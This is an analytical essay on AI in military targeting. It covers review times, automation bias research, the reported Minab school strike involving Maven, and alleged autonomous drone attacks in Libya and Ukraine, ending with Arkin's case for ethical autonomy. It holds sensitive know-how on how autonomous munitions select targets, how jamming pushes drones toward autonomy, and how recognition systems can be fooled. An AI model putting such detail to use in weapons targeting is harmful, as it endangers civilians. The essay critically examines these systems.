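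An invented scenario in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, shows what an approval might look like. A commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 a.m. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours studying the target's routine. The commander gets a confidence score of 0.94 and an estimate of civilian harm, and has ninety seconds to decide. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, asks the allied intelligence staff one question, and approves.

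A single number now summarizes sixteen hours of work. Like a detector's score, it means little unless someone has checked such scores against known outcomes. The commander also needs to know how old the pictures are and whether the supporting reports all originate from one source, but a summary can easily omit both.

The Cove proposes that the operator read aloud the score, the model's name and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each. A second officer would have to agree to strikes with a high risk to civilians. The lawyer would ask five questions, including whether the target is lawful based on evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. That is the right question to ask, but thirty seconds would leave only six for each question and its answer, so the proposal would also need to allow more time.

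### A thousand decisions an hour

The best-known figure for the speed that armies want is 1,000 decisions an hour, which comes from the same 2024 policy brief as the comparison of 20 people with 2,000. Probasco writes that Army leaders "hope" Maven will let firing units make that many high-quality decisions an hour. Army Times, citing the brief, called this the "ultimate goal". Neither source describes a unit that has achieved it. The figure includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it doesn't mean 1,000 strikes.

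Army Times reports that in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open, and passing the target to a Marine missile system took 743 minutes. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said in 2024 that the same step took less than one minute. These times measure how fast information travels between units, not how well anyone judged the target.

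One person making 1,000 decisions in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty approvers sharing the work would have 72 seconds per decision, but Probasco's 20 people were a whole targeting cell, and most members of such a cell would not have the authority to approve a strike. At The Cove's ninety seconds per decision, the force would need 25 approvers working without a break, and at ten minutes per decision it would need 167. If every decision also took thirty seconds of a lawyer's time, the force would need at least nine lawyers.

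So a force can have both speed and careful review if it pays for enough reviewers, but each reviewer it adds reduces the labour savings that make these systems attractive.

### What a review catches

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A human reviewer's value depends on how many of those 100 she catches. The table assumes that reviewers approve all 900 correct nominations.

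| Review | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| One reviewer who catches 10% of errors | 90 | 9.1% |
| One reviewer who catches 70% of errors | 30 | 3.2% |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% | 9 | 1.0% |

A reviewer who catches 10 per cent of errors provides almost no protection, but an official could still truthfully say that a person approved every strike. The last row is correct only if the two reviewers don't rely on the same faulty record.

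The share of requests that a reviewer approves is a poor measure of her quality. The careless one approves 990 of the 1,000, but a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if the list had only ten errors. A force could test its reviewers by slipping known false targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many they refuse. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, with images of weapons that aren't in the bags. The force should also count refusals of real targets, because a reviewer who catches 70 errors but rejects 90 real missile launchers may get people on her own side killed.

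The most disputed figure for review time comes from the war in Gaza, where officers told +972 Magazine they had about 20 seconds to review each name that Lavender marked. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 reported names in about 26 eight-hour days. According to +972, the officers used the time mainly to check that the target was a man. If most of the people wrongly marked were also men, that check would catch few errors.

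The Israeli military rejects this account, and outsiders can't resolve the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they refused. The Cove argues that, whichever account is right, a force that processes recommendations on this scale needs a written procedure for reviewing them. That's true, but the time spent on each review still matters, because an officer can check much more in 200 seconds than in 20.

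### Automation bias

Automation bias makes short reviews riskier. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* considers this bias a greater danger than autonomy, since even highly autonomous systems mostly work in teams with people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission if she bombs a crane because the software has labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission if she fails to check a target because the software has raised no alarm.

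The largest experiment with a military task is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

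People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right in half the rounds, no better than chance, so it would have contradicted the participant about half the time. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they gave way in nearly half of those disagreements.

People with some familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch to the AI's answer. Their predicted rate of switching was 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent among people with the least familiarity and 22 per cent among those with the most. On a broader index that also covered knowledge and experience, the rates were 20 per cent for the lowest group, 25 per cent for the middle and 16 per cent for the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

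Their result supports the idea that a short introduction to AI might leave officers worse off than none, while real expertise would help. But the experiment compared people who already had different backgrounds, rather than training anyone. Few of them were experts, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to nearly 0.9. Switching less also helps only when the advice is poor. With a very accurate system, the people who switched least would have made the most mistakes.

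The participants also identified only 2.65 of five practice pictures correctly on average, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to want help. Those who did better in practice switched slightly less often. When the adviser was thoroughly tested, people followed the human analyst more often than the AI, which suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is a general readiness to accept advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, so they expect trained operators to behave similarly. An experiment on operators at real targeting screens could test this.

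Real operators have made this kind of mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software tracks airborne objects and helps distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in those functions and partly to people, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

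Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's Patriot with AEGIS, the Navy's ship-defence system, for which training and procedure favoured human judgement. Relying on human judgement also carries risks. In 1988 the AEGIS cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident, and they recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of how an organisation uses its systems.

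In an online experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had civilians check facts with the help of AI predictions. The civilians also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. A targeting officer could look less carefully when the AI is confident and then trust her own hasty impression too much.

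The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people, who could see the AI's prediction. This makes sense for fact-checking, but in targeting it would remove people from the cases that look certain. Those may include a school that a database has wrongly listed as a military site for years.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

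The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Task & Purpose reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI in firing more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes.

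These averages don't measure how long anyone spent deciding. Planners had picked targets before the war began, and many people can work on different targets at once. An hour of review for each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken 25 people one 40-hour week. It is also unclear from Stanley's statement what the AI did. It could have done anything from summarising reports to recommending the target and the bomb. Jones and Kinsella repeat a former Israeli intelligence agent's boast that "sixty seconds" were enough for the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but the boast doesn't show how long anyone had considered those strikes.

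Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged the use of AI tools during the war. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his post of 11 March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also wrote in the post that AI could reduce work from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but they don't show how many wrong targets the humans caught.

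The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Jones and Kinsella quote, puts the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. By mid-March the Iranian Health Ministry had counted more than 1,200 civilian deaths, but nobody has shown publicly how many resulted from strikes that AI helped plan.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the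 site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran doesn't have.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted playground markings. Anyone can check these images, but the rest of the account comes mainly from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's own investigation. They told Bloomberg that American records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

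Staff then entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of the work now took several minutes. The officials said that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for final checks, and that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the record was sound.

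Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The company may be right about its contract, but staff may still have been relying on a check that nobody had built. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies. How many it misses matters more, because staff now have a better reason to expect a warning.

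A test by the company Vals gives some grounds for caution about such checks. Its researchers gave AI models public satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, with the dividing wall visible, and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, the worst result of any model. The request implied that there were targets to find, so a model asked whether the building was a school might have done better. The test doesn't show that any of these models played a part in the real strike.

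People who might have caught the error had also gone. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken that person 167 hours. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Nobody from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts. A reviewer who looked at recent images would have had a good chance of seeing the playground.

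United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In their view, the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they classed both this strike and one that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day as indiscriminate attacks. Their non-binding report concerns what the attackers were required to check, which is the same whether or not they used AI.

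The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Much of the coverage goes further than this evidence and describes the strike as an AI mistake. The false label was years old, and militaries have made the same kind of error without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because databases of protected sites still had its old address. At Minab, AI reportedly helped move a bad record through the process quickly, while some staff assumed that the software was checking it.

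It is still unknown whether a model or a person ranked the site so highly, what images the approving commander saw, how long the review took, and why staff believed Maven would warn them. Without those facts, nobody can say whether the strike would have happened if the same people had worked by hand with the same deadline and database.

The Pentagon's report might answer some of this. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had still not released the results in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*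 reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would decide when it is complete.

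## Weapons that select and strike a target after launch

With some weapons, a program makes part of the choice of target in flight, whereas a commander who approves a strike on a particular building has chosen the target before launch.

In the engage step, a pilot can still call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the missile launcher. A munition that works without a pilot repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its camera takes a picture, and a detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a score. The program discards any box whose label isn't on its target list or whose score is too low. It then picks one of the rest by a fixed rule, such as the highest score, and steers towards it. A bus beside the target would stop the attack only if somebody had trained the detector to recognize buses and written a rule to abort when one is there.

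In a 2021 statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the stored description of what to attack a "target profile". Rešlová reprints the statement in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war.

### What people leave open at launch

A heat-seeking missile chases an aircraft that the pilot has picked, so very little about the choice of target remains undecided after launch. The missile may instead follow a flare or another aircraft that crosses its view, but it doesn't search for targets.

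With many drones in Ukraine, an operator watching video marks a vehicle, and the drone follows it over the last metres by itself. According to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his soldiers use such systems but none that pick their own targets. Wood and colleagues discuss this "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. Because the operator has seen the vehicle, the main danger is that the tracker switches to another one.

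When a gun or missile battery defends a ship or base in automatic mode, people choose where it stands, when to switch it on and what counts as a threat, for instance anything that approaches low and faster than 200 metres a second. The battery then fires at whatever meets those criteria. Crews use this mode because they have little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, and if six come together the crew has about eight seconds for each. Few other things in the sky behave like an incoming missile, and people nearby can switch the battery off, but friendly aircraft can still become targets, as they did in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

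Among these weapons, a loitering munition that searches an area for a class of target leaves the most undecided at launch. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar that it detects transmitting. Its crew doesn't know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. The Turkish Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives into its target, can also work without an operator. It finds targets with a camera instead, and its manufacturer, STM, lists people among the possible targets.

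The Harpy's maker calls it an autonomous weapon, while others call it only a loitering munition. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has shifted over the decades. The Harpy meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and a landmine arguably does too.

What a weapon's sensor looks for matters more than how the weapon is labeled. An older, cruder weapon that seeks radar can be safer to leave unsupervised than one that uses a camera. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn remarked in the same article that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, whereas a camera system might classify the child as a soldier.

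### Why jamming pushes towards autonomy

A piloted drone needs a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. A jammer disrupts this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link tends to fail near the target, while the pilot is aiming, because the drone is then far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers.

To get around radio jamming, drone makers can switch frequencies or unroll a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, though the cable limits its range and can snag. They can also install a computer that finishes the attack, which has become cheap to do. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives a starting price of $249 for the Jetson Orin, a small computer that Ukrainian investigators have linked to four families of Russian weapons. One of these is the V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since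 February 2025. Because Ukraine also jams satellite navigation, the V2U finds its way by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect, because defenders can't listen for its radio signals.

If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 2 kilometres from the target, it flies for another 80 seconds (2,000 ÷ 25), and nobody can call it off. In that time a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 112 metres, and a bus at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than a kilometre. A pilot who had already marked a tank last saw it 80 seconds before the drone hits, but if the drone was sent to find a tank for itself, nobody has looked at the target before the strike.

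Once the link fails, any human on the loop can no longer intervene, and the drone spends those 80 seconds following an instruction that people gave before launch. It can fly home, crash in a field, carry on to the marked target, or search for a target. Flying home or crashing wastes the attack, so a force under heavy jamming has a strong reason to prefer the other two.

Better jamming lengthens the time a drone must fly without a pilot's control. If the link fails 5 kilometres from the target instead of 2, that time is 200 seconds. Effective jamming will stop many piloted drones, but it will also give the attacker more reason to do without pilots.

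### Libya, 2020

The claim that weapons have already killed people without a human choosing the target rests mostly on reports from Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia. Good evidence is scarce. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) explains that a drone that works with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video feed.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020, during the Libyan civil war. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and soldiers, and the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

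The passage mentions remotely piloted aircraft and Kargu-2s together without separating their attacks, and it does not make clear whether any attack took place without a link to an operator. Headlines announcing the age of killer robots therefore claimed much more than the passage supports.

It is also unclear whether the attack killed any soldiers. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported this uncertainty but said the UN experts implied that soldiers had died. The Verge quoted the panel as reporting that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, those words directly follow a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems, and the rest of the sentence describes how their crews operated them, so the "casualties" seem to be Pantsirs.

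Kallenborn thinks the report "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack. McDonald is more sceptical. He says the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously, but we don't necessarily know that it did, and the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles. A Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, so watching it wouldn't settle the matter. This evidence shows little more than that a weapon with an autonomous mode was present in the war.

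### Bakhmut, 2024

New Scientist published the Ukrainian claim on 10 June 2026, in an article listed in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew for about ten minutes, covering three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software picked out in the area. Operators saw no video and couldn't intervene. Piloted drones checked the area afterwards, and Tom's Hardware quotes the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

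Kokhanovskyy's account is more credible because he is a named insider and it is awkward for his own government, whose defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. But he also makes drones, and said that officials were discussing a looser ban with defence companies, so he has a commercial reason to advertise what the technology can do.

Nobody has published video of the attack, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The claim that these drones killed the soldiers is an inference from later observations by other drones, and artillery was also killing people on that front. The reported result accounts for perhaps three of the ten quadcopters. The others may have hit the same truck, missed, crashed, or struck something that nobody checked.

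Later accounts state the claim more firmly. Glavcom refers to confirmed deaths, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) turns the "couple" into at least two combatants. The evidence is still one man's account, which is more explicit than the Libyan report about the drones' mode but gives nearly as little information about what they hit.

### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

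In the third case, which left wreckage, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of a New York Times investigation into the attack.

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the remains of that drone, a Molniya, and others of the same model. They found cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer was unencrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed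 what they were. The article does not cover the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

A missing antenna means that nobody could steer the drone, but a drone without one could be flying to fixed coordinates. So could a drone that sends no radio signals. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* treats the missing antennas as only one indication. The code is the best evidence of a weapon that picks targets, but the experts who have described it work for one side in the war. An outside laboratory could check their reading of the code if Ukraine released the files.

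The attack was also less autonomous than the headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that the software was to choose the final aim point, perhaps a propane tank. On its approach, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. She also cautioned, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, that the Russian technology isn't autonomous at every stage of an operation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz rightly writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they had also selected a petrol station in a city.

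On this account, the drone flew into a building, and its software did not mistake three people for a propane tank. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building or might have hit it too, and nobody has shown whether the software had selected a target before the crash. The case is good evidence that Russia flies drones over a city with nobody able to call them off, and fairly good evidence that those drones choose their own aim points, but it is not evidence of how well they recognise people.

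Ukraine says that Russia has been testing drones that select and strike a target after launch in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea, against fuel storage and military equipment, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister. Meduza knows of no deaths from the tests, but they are hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's statement that a person still makes the final decision to engage.

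### What a camera can't tell

Recognition software on these drones sorts objects into broad classes, such as "military truck" or "person". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine offers developers 5 million labelled frames, which include tanks, air-defence systems and groups of infantry. A detector can only return the labels it was given, so one whose only classes are "vehicle" and "person" would label a soldier with his hands up as "person".

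Developers could add a class for surrender, but the gesture is hard to see. If a camera has 1,000 pixels across the picture and a wide lens that covers 200 metres of ground from a height of 100 metres, each pixel covers 20 centimetres, about twice the width of a hand. From 20 metres away, a pixel covers 4 centimetres and the hand is two or three pixels wide, but a drone flying at 25 metres a second is then 0.8 seconds from impact. A camera with four times as many pixels in each direction would help, but the small on-board computer would have sixteen times as many pixels to process.

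Even a perfect picture might not show whether a person can lawfully be attacked. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report that robots would find it difficult to establish whether someone is wounded and hors de combat, or whether soldiers are surrendering. A man lying still may be unconscious or aiming a rifle. A pilot can circle and watch what he does next, but a diving munition doesn't have time to do this. If a drone has no link to its operator, the operator also can't see a soldier drop his weapon in front of it to surrender.

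Soldiers could also exploit software that recognised surrender. If raised hands reliably made munitions turn away, nearly every soldier under attack would raise his hands, and some would pick up their rifles again afterwards. A force that saw this happen would be tempted to make the software require stronger evidence of surrender, which would put soldiers who were sincerely surrendering at greater risk.

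Civilian status is even harder to tell from a picture. Heyns gives the example of a weapon that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Telling them apart depends on what the person is doing and what he did a few minutes earlier, and a detector that processes one frame at a time lacks that information.

Fog, dust and unfamiliar terrain can degrade these weapons' target recognition, as they do when software shows matches to an analyst, but in flight no analyst can reject the bad matches. Kallenborn mentions a study in which changing a single pixel led image-recognition software to a radically different answer, though he considers it an open question how often such errors occur in real use. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones. That may save the tanks, but it could also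 send a drone on to something else that looks like a propane tank, such as a water tank beside a house. A drone that navigates by stored photographs may also search the wrong place if snow or shelling has changed the ground.

Published accuracy figures don't help much in assessing these weapons. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its Avengers software identifies 70 per cent of enemy military equipment in more than 100,000 video streams a month. That figure leaves out false detections, which matter at least as much when nobody is supervising the weapon.

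### Confining the weapon

Defenders of these weapons reply that the software needn't recognise everything if people limit the weapon to a small area, a short time and a distinctive type of target. The ICRC, which wants new rules, acknowledged in 2021 that armed forces already mostly used autonomous weapons this way, against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision.

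The risk of a wrong match grows with the area a munition searches and the time it spends searching. Suppose one civilian vehicle resembling a target passes through each square kilometre every hour, and the software wrongly matches 2 per cent of such vehicles. A munition that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes will encounter an average of 0.17 of these vehicles and make one wrong match in about 300 flights. A munition that searches 25 square kilometres for two hours will encounter an average of 50 and make one wrong match per flight.

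However, these limits work only if someone knows that the area is empty and the munition stays inside it, which is less certain if it navigates by camera. Limits on area and time also do little to protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, because this happens even on battlefields with no civilians nearby. Restricting the weapon to objects would protect them better, but the Kargu-2 and the Bakhmut quadcopters could attack people, according to their makers. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone was reportedly restricted to a narrow type of target, but people still sent it into a city. The ICRC sees military interest moving towards more types of target, larger areas and urban fighting.

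### Automated damage assessment

A munition that dives into its target destroys its own camera, so another sensor has to record the result. Software can assess the damage by aligning images from before and after the strike and marking what has changed. A classifier trained on earlier strikes then labels the object as destroyed or still working. The label is used to decide whether to attack again, so a wrong label produces a wrong target in the next round.

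Suppose a force attacks 100 missile launchers and destroys 90, and the software misclassifies one in ten of the wrecks and one in ten of the surviving launchers.

| | Software reports "destroyed" | Software reports "working" |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed (90) | 81 | 9 |
| Still working (10) | 1 | 9 |

The list for a second attack has 18 entries, and half of them are wrecks. Anyone still beside a wreck may well be wounded or helping the wounded, so these needless strikes would tend to hit people the law protects. One working launcher has also dropped off the list, and nobody is looking for it.

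Errors in identifying the target are harder to detect, since a burnt-out crane looks much like a burnt-out launcher. If 20 of the 100 vehicles were cranes and the software records every wreck as a launcher, the commander will overestimate the enemy's losses, and the force's statistics will show no wrong targets. If developers then train the next version on those records, a fifth of its new "launcher" pictures will show cranes, and that version will be more likely to attack cranes.

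Training on fresh combat images keeps a model up to date with the enemy's equipment. Ukraine regularly updates its training frames, mainly from DELTA, its combat system. These updates can correct old errors or add to them, depending on who labels the images and what other evidence they have. After the Kosovo campaign, experts could visit the sites and look for decoys. During a war, few people can do that behind enemy lines, so most labels will be based on the same kind of images that the software originally misclassified.

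## The argument that automation would reduce casualties and war crimes

Software makes mistakes about whom to attack, but so do soldiers, and soldiers sometimes kill civilians on purpose. The main argument for automation is that machines could do less harm than the people they replace. Its best-known version comes from Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin is a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

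1. Soldiers commit crimes because they are afraid, angry, exhausted or want revenge.
2. Machines have none of these feelings, and they don't need to protect themselves.
3. Engineers can build machines that follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Armed forces that use such machines in place of soldiers will therefore kill fewer people unlawfully.

Arkin expects machines to behave better than people, though not perfectly. He also expects them to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to report crimes they observe when they work alongside soldiers. He calls the remaining technical problems "daunting" and says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed.

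He compares machines with soldiers "under comparable circumstances", so his conclusion about total unlawful killing holds only if armies use the machines for roughly the same attacks they would have made without them.

### What soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army mental health survey from August and September 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, and was the first in its series to include questions on battlefield ethics. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property when it wasn't necessary. The table also gives other answers that Arkin reports and the torture figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours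 in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

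Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Soldiers who had lost a team member were also more likely to commit violations. Both findings fit Arkin's account of why soldiers commit crimes.

However, the survey provides little evidence about killing. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, list its questions about conduct, which cover insults, needless damage, hitting and kicking, and bending or ignoring the rules of engagement. A weapon that only fires at targets wouldn't replace soldiers who break furniture while searching houses. The headline figure of 10 per cent for all mistreatment is also uncertain. Warner and colleagues report that 13 per cent of the soldiers had damaged property needlessly, which is hard to reconcile with the lower overall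 figure unless the Marines behaved far better.

Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans by Strayer and Ellenhorn. It found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or taken part in murdering noncombatants. These figures count witnesses together with participants, so we can't use them to determine how many soldiers killed unlawfully.

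Human conduct can also improve. After another survey in 2007 found much the same behaviour, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. In sessions totalling 60 to 90 minutes, officers showed soldiers clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them. Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade before and after the training. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

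The researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison, and the soldiers may just have given the answers they had been taught. Still, if even half of the improvement was real, it was remarkable for an hour and a half of training. Machines would have to do better than trained soldiers, not just the soldiers of 2006.

### Mistakes that are not crimes

Soldiers also kill many civilians without anger or intent to break the law, by mistaking them for fighters. Larry Lewis, who has spent years studying these incidents for the US military, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. His report for the research organisation CNA (2018) describes several cases.

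In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The soldiers had come under attack every day for a week. They took the people for men because none wore a headscarf, and thought one had a weapon slung across his back. Their commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

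In February 2010, a drone crew in Uruzgan province watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. Analysts at another site told the crew that children were in the vehicles, but the crew didn't tell the ground troops who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

Lewis doesn't class these incidents as war crimes, because the law reserves that term for deliberate acts and serious negligence. A machine's lack of anger wouldn't have helped either. In Uruzgan, the problem was that a message didn't get through, which can also happen with an autonomous weapon. A machine's lack of fear might have made a difference in Kunar, though, because soldiers who expect an attack at any moment have a good reason to shoot first.

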